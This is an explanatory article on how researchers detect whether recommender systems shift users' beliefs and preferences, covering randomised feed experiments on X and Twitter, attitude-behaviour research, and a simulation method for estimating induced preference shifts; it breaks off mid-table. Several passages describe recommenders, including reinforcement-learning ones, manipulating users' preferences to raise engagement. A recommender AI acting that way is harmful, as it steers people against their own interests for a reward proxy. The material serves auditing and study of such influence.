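# Behavioural and self-report methods for detecting whether recommender systems change users' beliefs and preferences

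## What it means for a recommender to change a user

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a user sees, such as posts on Facebook and X, videos on YouTube and TikTok, songs on Spotify, films on Netflix and products on Amazon. These services hold far more items than anyone could look through, so the software scores the candidates and shows the user those with the highest scores. The scores are commonly predictions, based on past behaviour, of how likely the user is to click on, watch or buy an item.

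Recommenders plainly affect what people see and do. It is harder to establish whether they also change what people believe and want, and researchers from several disciplines have studied this with different methods. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) reviews 144 articles on the effects of recommenders, defined broadly enough to include route planners and chatbots. It finds that terminology varies between studies and that their results are often inconsistent. Part of the difficulty is that "the recommender changed its users" can mean several things.

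### The feedback loop

Recommendations affect what users do, which in turn affects what they are recommended next. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, describe this loop with three variables: what the platform shows, what the user engages with, and what the user thinks. Suppose someone watches a few videos about immigration to the end. The recommender promotes whatever holds attention, so it shows them more of these videos. After some weeks, the viewer thinks immigration is a more pressing problem than before. The viewer then searches for such videos or subscribes to channels that make them, which leads the recommender to show even more.

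The platform's engineers directly control only the link from engagement to recommendations. The links from what people see to what they think, and from what they think to what they click, depend on human psychology and everything else in a person's life. The feedback loop also doesn't have to keep escalating, because a ranking rule may limit how uniform a feed can get and people have limited time to spend on it. Stray and colleagues judged in 2023 that each link probably exists in some form, with effects that may be small and may vary with context. They knew of no study of real users that had measured what people see, think and click consistently enough to connect the links.

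*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) gives a mathematical analysis of the contextual bandit, a common type of recommender that learns by offering items and recording the response. Designers of these recommenders treat each user's tastes as fixed. In the paper's model, tastes drift towards whatever the recommender offers, so the recommender changes the tastes it is estimating. If it relies heavily on items that have already done well and seldom tries others, tastes in the model can polarize. This result depends on the assumed drift, and whether real people's tastes drift this way, and how far, is an empirical question.

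### Exposure, behaviour and the person

A person's exposure, behaviour and internal states can all differ after they use a recommender. Exposure is the set of items that reached them. Behaviour includes their clicks, watch time, purchases and the accounts they follow. The internal states are beliefs, which are what the person takes to be true or likely, and preferences, which are how they value one item or outcome against another, given those beliefs. Exposure and behaviour can change a great deal without any change in beliefs or preferences.

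Suppose a user clicks on 10% of the posts they see, regardless of subject. At first, 20 of every 100 posts they see are political, and later 40 are.

| | Political posts per 100 | Click rate, political | Click rate, other | Political clicks | Political share of clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 20 | 10% | 10% | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| Later, same user | 40 | 10% | 10% | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Later, user half as interested in politics | 40 | 5% | 10% | 2 of 8 | 25% |

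In the second row, the political share of clicks doubles although nothing about the user has changed. An analyst with only the click log might report that the user had become more political. The log is more misleading in the third row, where the political share rises although the user's interest in politics has halved.

Dividing clicks by exposure works in this toy case only because the example specifies how the user clicks. For real people, researchers have to assume a choice model, which is a rule linking beliefs, preferences and the options on screen to the probability of each choice. If the model is wrong, the conclusion may be wrong too.

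Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, formalise the difficulty. Each user has true initial preferences over all items, which nobody observes. At each step the recommender presents a set of items and the user gives feedback only on those, so every other item is recorded as "unrated". The record therefore depends on both what the user likes and what the recommender presented.

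Political debate across a whole network can become less segregated without anyone having to change their mind. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, would reduce segregation. In that analysis, users see only opinion leaders they already retweeted, so the entire effect comes from users spreading their attention more evenly over existing ties.

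Researchers can infer what people think from what they do, or they can ask them. A behavioural measure is a record of what a user does. A self-report measure is a user's answer to a question about a belief, a preference, an attitude (a favourable or unfavourable view of a person, group or policy) or an experience. Platform data can include both kinds of measure. A star rating is stored alongside clicks, and recommender engineers routinely treat both as "feedback", but a user who gives a film four stars is answering a question about how good it was. The rating is therefore a self-report, and it is open to the same errors as survey answers. An answer to "how often do you use X?" is also a self-report, even though the question is about behaviour.

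In the experiment reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) measured all three layers. They used a browser extension to save the first 100 posts in some participants' feeds (exposure), collected the lists of accounts that participants followed (behaviour), and surveyed participants' political attitudes (self-report). Following an account is hard to classify because it is a behaviour that also changes what the user sees afterwards.

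### Changed compared with what

People's beliefs and preferences also change for reasons unrelated to a recommender, as they get older, watch the news and are persuaded by friends. A difference in a user between January and June is therefore not enough to show that the recommender changed them. A user who looks the same in June may still have been affected, if the recommender prevented a change that would otherwise have happened.

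Statisticians handle this with potential outcomes. Let Y(A) be a user's belief after six months under recommender A, and Y(B) the same user's belief after the same six months under alternative B. The induced shift for that user is

Y(A) − Y(B).

Only one of the two outcomes ever occurs. The statistician Paul Holland named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. *Identifying culture as cause* points out that the problem is one of identification, not estimation, so a larger sample does not reveal the missing outcome.

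An invented example shows why a recommender's effect should be reported with the alternative it is compared against. On a scale from 0 to 100, a user's confidence that crime is rising is 50 in January and 60 in June, after using the platform's recommender. In June it would have been 57 with a chronological feed, and 62 if the user had left the platform and watched more television. The change over time is +10, but the recommender's induced shift is +3 against the chronological feed and −2 against leaving the platform. All three figures are correct, and any of them could be used in a headline.

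Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) similarly argue in *Making Amplification Measurable* that saying an algorithm amplifies exposure to some kind of content means comparing it with another algorithm, and that no baseline is neutral. A comparison with each of the usual baselines answers a different question.

- A chronological feed is the most practical alternative, because some platforms already offer it. On X in 2023 it also confined users to accounts they followed, whereas the algorithmic feed brought in posts from outside and reordered the rest. A comparison of the two therefore mixes the effect of selection with the effect of order.
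- Random items would strip out personalisation altogether. Many users would presumably find such a feed dull and use it less, and the comparison would pick that up too.
- Having no platform at all brings in whatever the person does with the freed time.
- People might also find items for themselves. *To Recommend or Not?* compares a recommender with an "organic" process in which users search unaided, and does so with models because a credible world without recommenders is hard to come by.

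The definition should also include a time horizon. Stray and colleagues report that users in some experiments took three to six months to adapt to a new algorithm. Publishers adapt too. After Facebook reduced the reach of sensational posts about health and politics, some publishers turned to sensational posts about crime. The effect after a month may differ considerably from the effect after users and publishers have adjusted.

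### Why researchers assign feeds at random

The obvious substitute for the missing outcome is another person. Researchers could compare people who use feed A with people who use feed B, but that difference has two parts:

observed difference = (average induced shift among A's users) + (what A's users would have believed under B − what B's users believe under B).

Users of different feeds can also differ because different kinds of people choose each feed, and this selection effect can be large. Before the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues began, 24% of participants were already using X's chronological feed by choice. They were more likely than the other participants to have a college education (63% against 56%) and to use X for hard news (73% against 68%). Either difference might have produced a gap in political attitudes between the two groups.

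Some researchers use matching to try to remove the effects of selection. *Algorithmic Cultivation* (2026), a study of how people's writing changes after they first engage with an algorithmic feed, pairs those users with similar users who never did. Matching can balance only the traits the researchers have recorded. A user's desire for control, for example, isn't logged but could influence both which feed they choose and how they react to it.

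Random assignment balances both recorded and unrecorded traits. If a coin flip decides who gets A and who gets B, the two groups are alike on average in everything that came before, and in what they would have believed under either feed. The second bracket is then zero apart from chance, so the difference in group averages estimates the average of Y(A) − Y(B), though not the shift in any one person.

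Platforms apply the same logic to behaviour. *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models* (Vlontzos, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Spotify withholds a small random fraction of recommendations to learn which listeners would have played the music anyway. Spotify counted plays after a recommendation within minutes or hours, but plays without one over two days, so subtracting one rate from the other gave no valid effect. Y has to be defined the same way under both conditions. Even a valid subtraction would show only that the recommendation caused some listening, and the listener's taste might be unchanged.

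Randomised comparisons also assume that one person's outcome does not depend on which feed other people got. This is called the stable unit treatment value assumption, and Pappalardo and colleagues warn that experiments on social platforms may not satisfy it. If users under A repost what they see, some of it reaches users under B, and the comparison group no longer shows what would happen without A. Such leakage will often make the two groups more alike, so the effect looks smaller than it is. A comparison between individuals will also miss anything that affects everybody at once, such as a change in what publishers produce.

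### Reading the size of an effect

Participants do not always use the feed they are assigned. Gauthier and colleagues paid people to stay on one feed for about seven weeks, and 85% said afterwards that they had done so always or most of the time. Among those with the browser extension, where the researchers could check, the figure was 89%. Excluding participants who did not comply would reintroduce selection bias, because people who abandon a feed are unlikely to be a random subset. The standard practice is to estimate the intention-to-treat effect, which compares everyone according to the feed they were assigned, whichever one they used.

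Comparing users by the group they were assigned to understates a feed's effect when some of them use the other group's feed. Suppose one feed moves each of its users by 10 points, the other has no effect, and 15% of each group uses the other group's feed. The first group then moves by 8.5 points on average and the second by 1.5, so the measured difference is 7 points instead of 10.

Surveys use different scales, so researchers often express effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers spread around their average. Gauthier and colleagues found that, among people who had been on the chronological feed, assignment to the algorithmic feed moved an index of attitudes on policy and current news by 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). If attitudes follow a bell curve, a shift of that size moves a person from the middle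 of the sample to about the 55th percentile.

The size of an effect in standard deviations depends on how much answers vary in the sample. A shift of 2 points is 0.1 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 20 points, and 0.2 if it is 10. An average can also hide differences between people. An average shift of 0.12 standard deviations could mean that everyone moved slightly, or that one person in ten moved by 1.2 and the rest did not move. Stray and colleagues suggest that the effects of recommenders may be small for most people and occasionally much larger for a few.

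### Influence is not yet manipulation

An experiment that finds an induced shift shows influence, but whether that influence is manipulative or harmful is a separate question. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sets out four relevant considerations: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Incentive is whether changing people raises the reward on which developers train the system. Intent, as the paper uses the term, requires no inner life, only that the system can be understood as planning around the effect rather than producing it by accident. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of the attempt to change them.

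A significant change in preference is not necessarily manipulation. A news recommender that leaves its readers better informed has changed their beliefs, and software that picks the order of maths exercises would be useless if it did not change its students. People can also ask to be influenced in these ways. Identifying harm is also difficult if harm means that a person would have been better off without the recommender's action, because someone has to estimate what would have happened instead and judge which outcome is better. Users might well have drifted towards more polarized views on their own, and it is not obvious that this drift should be the standard for a healthy outcome.

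In the X experiment, the algorithmic feed raised engagement and shifted attitudes. This fits a system that promotes engaging posts and changes opinions as a by-product. It fits less obviously with a system that benefits from the opinions themselves, but the data are not enough to tell which is correct. Carroll and colleagues suggest putting part of the question to users by asking how much time they would want to spend on Facebook next month, and whether they approve of a change in themselves once it has occurred. They concede that this would not remove the value judgements, since a platform may have its own reasons to ignore the answers.

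## How beliefs and preferences are linked to behaviour

Economists infer what people value from what they choose, a method they call revealed preference. If someone takes an apple when they could have had an orange, the economist concludes that they preferred the apple. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) traces the idea to a 1938 paper by Paul Samuelson and contrasts it with stated preference, which researchers obtain by asking people what they prefer.

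Recommenders that rank by engagement rely on the same inference. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, including retweeting, replying and lingering for at least two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes such algorithms as optimising for revealed preferences, because they treat engagement with a post as a sign that the user wants to see it.

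### What the inference requires

Revealed preference works under fairly strict conditions.

- **Known options.** Taking the apple is no evidence about oranges if there were none left. On a feed, this calls for a record of exposure as well as clicks.
- **Known beliefs.** A person who thinks the orange is rotten may take the apple and still prefer oranges. In the same way, a user may skip a film they would have loved because they expect it to be dull.
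- **Stable and consistent preferences.** If someone picks apples over oranges, oranges over pears and pears over apples, no single ranking fits their choices. If their tastes drift between January and June, pooling the two months mixes two rankings.
- **Few mistakes.** People tap the wrong thumbnail, or fall asleep while the next episode plays.

The stability condition is hard to apply in studies of induced shifts, because these studies test whether preferences change. Researchers can assume at most that preferences stay constant within each measurement period, and then compare periods.

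Ashton and Franklin complain that writers on recommenders use "preference" for almost anything in a user's head, including their mood and their beliefs about the world. Researchers may then conclude that a recommender changed people's taste in films when it only convinced them that a particular film is good.

### Three changes that produce the same clicks

A small choice model shows why behaviour alone can't identify which internal state moved. Suppose the probability that a user clicks on an item is

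P(click) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + v·p)).

Here p is the user's estimate of the chance that the item is good, v is the value they place on a good item, and a is the effect of how the item is presented, including its position and thumbnail size. The formula turns the score a + v·p into a probability, and a score of zero gives 50%.

If a = −2, v = 4 and p = 0.5, the score is −2 + 2 = 0, so the user clicks on items of this kind half the time. Some months later, the user clicks on them 73% of the time. Any one of three changes would produce that figure, because each raises the score from 0 to 1.

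| What changed | Click rate now | User's stated chance that the item is good | Click rate with the old presentation restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief: p rose from 0.5 to 0.75 | 73% | 75% | 73% |
| Value: v rose from 4 to 6 | 73% | 50% | 73% |
| Presentation: a rose from −2 to −1 | 73% | 50% | 50% |

A click log provides data for only the second column. The platform can fill in the last column by showing the item in its old position on randomly chosen occasions. If clicks fall back to 50% on those occasions, the change in presentation caused the increase and the user has not changed.

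Belief and value enter the model only as a product, and 4 × 0.75 equals 6 × 0.5, so varying the presentation will not separate them. Researchers can instead elicit beliefs, for instance by asking users how likely an item is to be good before they open it. An experiment on the film site MovieLens collected beliefs about items in a similar way. Researchers can also set the belief themselves. If trustworthy reviews convinced every user that an item had a 90% chance of being good, the user whose belief had risen would click 83% of the time and the user whose value had risen 97%.

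The click rate can also stay the same when both beliefs and preferences change. If v doubles to 8 while p halves to 0.25, the user cares twice as much about good items but expects half as many of them, and still clicks 50% of the time.

A change in how erratic a person's choices are can also look like a change in their beliefs or preferences. In these models, the score is measured relative to how erratic the choices are. If the user who clicks 73% of the time becomes half as erratic, their score doubles from 1 to 2 and they click 88% of the time, even though their beliefs, their values and the presentation have not changed.

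Asking users about their beliefs helps only if they can report the beliefs they act on. Inferring preferences by training a model on activity logs also requires an assumption about how users make choices, even if that assumption is unstated.

### How well attitudes predict behaviour

In the toy model, a user's beliefs and preferences determine their clicks, apart from chance. Psychologists have been measuring how closely the two are linked to behaviour in real people since the 1930s, usually by studying attitudes. In many of their theories, an attitude combines a person's beliefs about a thing with the value they put on its features, much as v·p does.

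Early studies found only a weak link between attitudes and behaviour. *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, a handbook chapter by Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues, describes how the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled across the United States with a young Chinese couple, who received courteous service at almost every hotel and restaurant. LaPiere then wrote to the same establishments to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, and nearly all of those that answered said no. Critics pointed out that the people who answered the letters may not have been the ones who served the couple. By 1969 the psychologist Allan Wicker had reviewed dozens of studies and found that correlations between attitudes and behaviour rarely exceeded .30 and were often near zero. A correlation of .30 means that differences in attitude account for about 9% of the variation in behaviour.

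Much of the weak link between attitudes and behaviour came from a mismatch between the two measures. In *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, Ajzen and Fishbein (1977) argued that any behaviour has a target, an action, a context and a time, and that attitudes predict it well only if the attitude question matches it in at least target and action. This is called the principle of compatibility. A general attitude towards religion, for example, poorly predicts whether someone performs any one religious act. When researchers added up 100 religious behaviours, the same general attitudes correlated with the total at between .61 and .71. Questions about a specific act can predict that act well. Women's attitudes towards breastfeeding, recorded late in pregnancy, correlated at .67 with how they fed their babies over the first six weeks.

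The meta-analysis *Attitudes and the prediction of behavior* (Kraus, 1995) statistically pooled 88 earlier studies. Eight of them provide the cleanest evidence that attitudes predict behaviour better when the two measures match closely, because they varied that match and held everything else constant. In those eight, attitudes towards the behaviour itself correlated with it at .54, while general attitudes towards the object of the behaviour correlated with it at only .13.

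Suppose a survey asks people whether immigration should be lower, and a log records whether they clicked on one particular video about immigration. The two measures will probably be almost unrelated even if both are accurate, so a weak correlation is no reason to discard the survey. Researchers can instead ask about the specific act, or add up many acts, such as searches, subscriptions and videos watched to the end. Logs make it easy to count many acts, but a total based on activity in a feed also reflects what the recommender offered. Searches are probably a better guide because the user starts them.

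#### What the meta-analyses found

Across all the studies in Kraus's review, the average correlation between attitudes and behaviour was lower, at .36 (an unweighted estimate reported by Ajzen and colleagues). Attitudes predicted behaviour better when they were certain, stable and easy to bring to mind, when people's feelings and beliefs about the object agreed, and when people had direct experience of it. Correlations were also higher in studies where participants reported their own behaviour. This makes studies harder to compare, because a survey that asks people both what they think and what they do will tend to show a stronger correlation than one that checks answers against a log.

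The link between attitudes and behaviour also depends on how difficult the behaviour is and how much social pressure people face. *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* (Wallace, Paulson and colleagues, 2005) pooled 797 studies and found a correlation of .41 when both were average, and a weaker one when either was higher.

Most of this research concerns familiar things, so the direction of cause is unclear, because past experience with an object can shape both the attitude and the later behaviour. To avoid this problem, the meta-analysis in *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior* (Glasman and Albarracín, 2006) covers only objects that were new to participants. In a typical experiment, students learned about an unfamiliar puzzle, product or university exam policy, reported their attitude to it, and then had a chance to act, for instance by choosing which puzzles to play with or voting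 on the policy. Across 128 experimental conditions and 4,598 participants, the average correlation between attitude and later behaviour was .52.

The correlation varied with how people had formed and reported the attitude:

| Comparison | Weaker link | Stronger link |
|---|---|---|
| What the attitude question was about | The object: .44 | The behaviour: .58 |
| Information people received | Two-sided: .43 | One-sided: .55 |
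| How often people expressed the attitude | Once: .48 | Repeatedly: .59 |
| Whether people focused on the same thing (feelings or usefulness) when answering and when acting | Low match: .23 | High match: .56 |

The last row may be the most relevant to feeds. Questionnaires prompt people to think about reasons, but people mostly scroll for enjoyment. This mismatch could make their answers differ from their clicks even if they are honest and know themselves well.

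The evidence on direct experience is less consistent. Attitudes and behaviour were less correlated in conditions where people had tried the object than in the rest (.41 against .52), contrary to Kraus's finding. But once Glasman and Albarracín controlled for other differences between conditions, direct experience was associated with a higher correlation.

New objects are a reasonable stand-in for recommended items, many of which the user has never seen. The studies' setting was much less like a feed, since nearly all of them took place in laboratories, mostly with college students, and in 44% of conditions the researchers measured behaviour immediately after the attitude. Even under these favourable conditions, a correlation of .52 leaves nearly three quarters of the variation in behaviour unexplained.

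#### When the attitude changes

A correlation across people doesn't establish how much behaviour changes when an experimenter changes what someone thinks or wants. Ajzen and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 47 experiments that successfully changed people's intentions. On average, intentions shifted by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36, a little over half as much.

Gauthier and colleagues measured an attitude shift of 0.12 standard deviations on X. If a similar ratio applied to that shift, the matching change in behaviour would be about 0.07 standard deviations. This is a guess, since attitudes on policy are not intentions to act, but it suggests that a recommender could change opinions enough to show up in a survey without a detectable change in behaviour.

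### Habit

People also act out of habit. In *Habit and intention in everyday life*, Ouellette and Wood (1998) reviewed research on how past behaviour predicts future behaviour. They conclude that people can repeat well-practised behaviour in a stable setting without much deliberation, but that conscious intentions guide behaviour when it is not well learned or when the setting is unstable or difficult.

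Opening a social media app over breakfast is a well-practised behaviour in a stable setting. Someone who has lost interest in the app may keep opening it out of habit for months, so their logged behaviour stays the same although their preference has changed. A recommender may also build a habit in a user who values the service no more than before. Researchers can infer preferences from behaviour more easily after a disruption, such as a new phone or a redesigned home screen, because for a while the user has to decide whether to open the app.

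Russell Fazio's MODE model, a related psychological theory, concerns the choice itself. When people have both the motivation and the opportunity to think, they can work out how they feel about something and act on it. When they lack either, only attitudes that come readily to mind have much influence, and people without such attitudes respond to whatever stands out. In terms of the choice model, someone scrolling in a hurry without strong views responds mostly to *a*.

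### Wanting to want something else

Revealed preference also assumes that a person has one set of preferences to reveal. *Behaviorism is Not Enough* (Ekstrand and Willemsen, 2016) repeats an example that Neil Hunt of Netflix gave in a 2014 conference talk. Netflix judged its recommender largely by whether people watched, and that measure cannot distinguish between users who get value from the service and users who are addicted to it.

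Ashton and Franklin describe such cases with meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. A guilty pleasure, for example, is something a person likes but wishes they didn't. They argue that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. Walking past a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch, but not their wish to be healthy.

When a user's preferences are inconsistent, the choice model needs more than one v. Suppose a user values a certain kind of video at 6 late at night and at 2 when planning their evening in advance. With a = −2 and p = 0.5, they click 73% of the time at night and 27% of the time when planning. If half of their choices happen at night, the overall rate is 50%. If the recommender learns to send notifications at night, so that three quarters of the choices happen then, the rate rises to 62%. Neither value has changed,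 but an analyst who fits a single v to all the clicks will conclude that the user has come to value the videos more.

How badly this can mislead a platform depends on what it optimises. Lankireddy and colleagues summarise a 2024 model by Kleinberg and colleagues in which a platform aims to maximise the benefit to its users but observes only their engagement. In the model, users get minimal benefit if the platform treats engagement as a proxy for benefit. This result shows that the problem is possible but doesn't measure how often it occurs on real platforms.

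### Choices that create preferences

Choosing something can also make a person like it. Ashton and Franklin cite Dan Ariely and Michael Norton's 2008 paper *How actions create not just reveal preferences* for the point that behaviour and preferences affect each other. Someone who clicks on a cycling video only because it was at the top of the page may decide that they must be interested in cycling, and look for more.

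This complicates the test in the table of three changes. Suppose a recommender raises a by putting an item in a better position, and the extra clicks then raise v. If researchers restore the old presentation after a week, the click rate may fall back to 50%. If they wait six months, it may settle at 60%. The remaining ten percentage points are a change in the user, which the better position caused through the user's own clicks. A test at only one date would show only part of this process.

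### What Twitter users engaged with and what they said they wanted

Milli and colleagues compared the two kinds of preference on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US users through an online panel. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and hid the page so that nobody saw the tweets before rating them. The researchers also retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. They said whether they wanted to see similar tweets, what emotions the author expressed and what emotions they felt themselves. For political tweets, they also said how the tweet made them feel about their own side and the other side.

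Compared with the chronological tweets, those chosen by the ranking algorithm differed as follows, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feeling about their opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's feeling about their own side | +0.08 |
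| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's internal experiments had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. Milli and colleagues conclude that the algorithm satisfies revealed preferences rather than stated ones, particularly for politics. The result for political tweets supports this conclusion. Across all tweets, though, people slightly preferred those the algorithm selected, so the conflict between revealed and stated preferences is narrower than the conclusion implies.

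The behavioural and self-report evidence are also hard to compare, because the behavioural evidence is total time on Twitter, from experiments on other users, while the self-reports concern individual tweets. People might spend longer on a service they find better overall while disliking its political tweets, without being inconsistent. A better test would record whether people lingered on tweets they said they didn't want.

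Participants reported how each tweet made them feel straight after reading it, and Milli and colleagues note that these reactions may not persist, so the study doesn't show that Twitter had a lasting effect on anyone. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. Rating about twenty tweets in a row is tiring and unlike ordinary scrolling.

#### Ranking by what people say

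In an exploratory analysis, the researchers built a "stated preference" timeline for each person from the ten tweets they most wanted to see, out of roughly twenty they had rated. This timeline had less anger and less partisan content than the engagement timeline. The drop in partisan content came mostly from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. The tweets were less hostile towards the reader's own side but about as hostile towards the other side, and readers' feelings about either side did not differ significantly between the two timelines.

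What people say they want is therefore not necessarily more enlightened than what they click. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues, which defined groups by race or religion. That study found that ranking by engagement increased people's exposure to their own group, while ranking by stated preference reduced it. People may, on reflection, endorse favouring their own political side.

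The exercise used only twenty tweets, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so it can't show what a platform could do with all its posts. No one used the resulting feed, either. Northwestern University (2026) reports a two-month study with weekly surveys that compared engagement-based and chronological feeds with a third that demoted very frequent posters and toxic posts. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people's enjoyment of the platform did not drop, which suggests that enjoyment doesn't depend on ranking purely by engagement.

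### Whether to believe the answers or the choices

Ekstrand and Willemsen argue for asking users directly. They object to what they call behaviourism in recommender research, which is ignoring what users say when it conflicts with what they do. They see two possible explanations for such a conflict. The user may not understand their own desires, in which case recommendations based on behaviour will serve them well. Or the user may be unhappy with their behaviour and want to change it, in which case those recommendations entrench it. Behaviour logs look the same in both cases. Ekstrand and Willemsen also point out that randomised tests on platforms measure how a new design affects behaviour but are often poor at explaining why.

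They concede that behavioural signals have a strong record. Xavier Amatriain, drawing on experience at Netflix and elsewhere, judged them better than explicit signals "almost always". This record calls for some caution because platforms commonly judge recommendations by how users respond to them. We would expect past clicks to predict future clicks well, but that doesn't show whether people are glad they clicked.

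A more serious argument for relying on behaviour is that people have to give something up when they act on a preference, but not when they report one. Watching a two-hour documentary takes up an evening, whereas telling a survey that one would like more documentaries takes little effort and may be flattering. Ashton and Franklin also accept that people may misreport their preferences and that the wording of a question can sway them. On this view, differences between what people say and what they do come mostly from errors in self-reports.

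Some behaviour is better evidence of preferences than other behaviour. Paying for a film or cancelling a subscription takes money or effort, so it is good evidence of what a person values, given what they believe. A click takes almost no effort, so it is weaker evidence. With autoplay, stopping takes effort and continuing takes none, so continued watching is weak evidence too. People may also hide an attitude when acting on it would be unpleasant. LaPiere's hotel keepers could easily refuse Chinese guests by letter, but refusing a couple standing at the desk might have caused a scene. Their polite service was therefore probably a worse guide to what they thought than their letters.

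Researchers can also attach consequences to answers. Participants in the Twitter study knew of no reason why their ratings would alter their feeds, so they could give careless or self-flattering answers without expecting any effect on what they saw. Ekstrand and Willemsen propose letting users choose among several recommendation algorithms, with an explanation of each. A user who picks one gets the feed it produces, and makes that choice while thinking about what they want.

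## Inferring change from activity logs and audits

Platforms record what each user clicks, watches and rates, often for years. Researchers who cannot run an experiment can follow the same users through these records and look for signs that their beliefs or preferences have changed.

A single snapshot shows only how users differ from each other. People who see many crime videos may search for crime news more than others do, but perhaps they always did. With repeated observations, researchers can subtract each user's starting point. This removes every trait that stays fixed over the period, such as upbringing, even if nobody recorded it.

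Suppose that among users of feed A, crime makes up 10% of searches in January and 14% in June, while among users of feed B it rises from 6% to 8%. The gap between the groups grows from 4 percentage points to 6, an increase of 2. Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. The 2-point increase is the effect of using feed A instead of feed B only if A's users would otherwise have changed by the same amount as B's users did. Researchers can check whether the two groups' searches changed in parallel before January, but they can't check how A's users would have changed afterwards if they had used feed B.

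### What still confounds repeated observations

The two groups may have diverged for reasons unrelated to their feeds. A listener who was 17 when the log began is 22 five years later, and tastes change a lot between those ages. The subtraction removes the effect of news events that affect everyone equally. But an election campaign probably affects people who follow politics more, and one feed may have more of them.

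Changing exposure is a problem even for a single user, so researchers need to know what the screen showed on each date as well as what the user clicked.

Timing alone can't show that a recommendation caused an interest, because recommenders are built to predict interests. Suppose a couple expecting a baby watch a video about morning sickness. The recommender has learned from earlier users that such viewers go on to watch pram reviews, so it shows the couple one before they have thought about prams. The recommendation comes before the interest in the log, although the couple would have wanted a pram anyway. The better a recommender predicts, the more often this will happen.

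Average click rates can also change because users leave. Suppose that in January, 50 users click on 20% of the political posts they see and another 50 click on 5%, for an average of 12.5%. If 30 of the less interested users leave by June, the average among those who remain is 15.7%, although nobody's behaviour has changed. Comparing the remaining 70 users with their own January records avoids this error, because their average was 15.7% then too. But this comparison misses changes that cause people to leave. If a feed puts some users off politics and they close their accounts, the logs of those who stay won't show that change.

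### Estimating preferences under a recommender nobody has used

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a five-step method that uses logs to predict, before a platform deploys a new recommender, how it would change people's preferences.

1. **Collect slates and choices.** A slate is the list of items that the recommender offers at one step. The log must contain each slate and the item the user chose from it.
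2. **Assume a choice model.** A list of numbers x describes each item's features, and a list of weights u describes the user's current preferences. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives u·x, the value of the item to the user. The probability of choosing an item is proportional to its share of the slate times e^(β(u·x)), where β is how consistently the user follows their preferences.
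3. **Learn how preferences move.** A neural network takes a user's past slates and choices and outputs a probability distribution over their next preferences. Nobody can observe those preferences, so the training uses choices instead. The choice model converts the network's output into a prediction of what the user will pick from the next slate, and training adjusts the network until it assigns high probability to what users did pick.
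4. **Simulate the new recommender.** The new recommender produces a slate, the trained network predicts a choice, and both go into the user's history as if they had happened. Repeating this many times gives an estimate of how preferences would develop.
5. **Compare with a baseline.** The researchers run the same simulation with random recommendations and call the result "natural preference shifts".

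Earlier simulations used hand-written rules for how preferences change, whereas this method assumes only the choice model and learns the rules from data.

Natural shifts would ideally be measured in users who could see and consider all available content without a recommender. No such users exist, so Carroll and colleagues instead use simulated users who are shown random slates. These simulated users have to choose something from every slate, so they can't give up on a random feed as real people might.

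#### The distance formula

The distance between the preferences a recommender induces and the natural ones is

D = Σₜ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·nₜ].

xₜ is the item the user chooses at step t under the recommender being tested, uₜ is their preferences at that step, and nₜ is what their preferences would have been under random recommendations. E averages over possible runs of the simulation, and Σ sums over the steps. D is how much more users value the items they choose than they would have valued the same items if their preferences had developed naturally.

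In the experiments, preferences and items are directions on a circle, and the value of an item is the cosine of the angle between the two. If a recommender has turned a user's preferences by 60 degrees and the user picks an item that matches the new direction exactly, the item is worth 1 to them. It would have been worth 0.5 under their natural preferences, so this step adds 0.5 to D.

The formula counts only changes that affect the value of the chosen items. If a recommender made someone lose interest in jazz while showing them only football, that change would add nothing to D.

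#### Results on simulated users

All the results come from simulated users, since only a simulation provides true preferences to check the estimates against. The dataset had 10,000 simulated histories of ten steps each, and three quarters of them were used for training. The users started with similar preferences and gradually adopted ones that they expected their feeds to satisfy. The researchers also made users' choices more predictable in two regions of the circle, so that a recommender could gain engagement by moving users there. The experiment tests whether the method would detect manipulation that is known to be there, but it can't show how often real recommenders manipulate people.

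The table compares three recommenders. The short-sighted one maximises engagement at the next step. The two long-horizon ones use reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to maximise total engagement over many steps, and one of them is also penalised for moving users away from their initial and natural preferences. Each distance is the difference between the engagement figure and the natural value that Carroll and colleagues report.

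| Recommender | Value of chosen items to users | Value of the same items under natural preferences | True distance D | Distance estimated by the learned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 2.01 | 3.70 | not reported |
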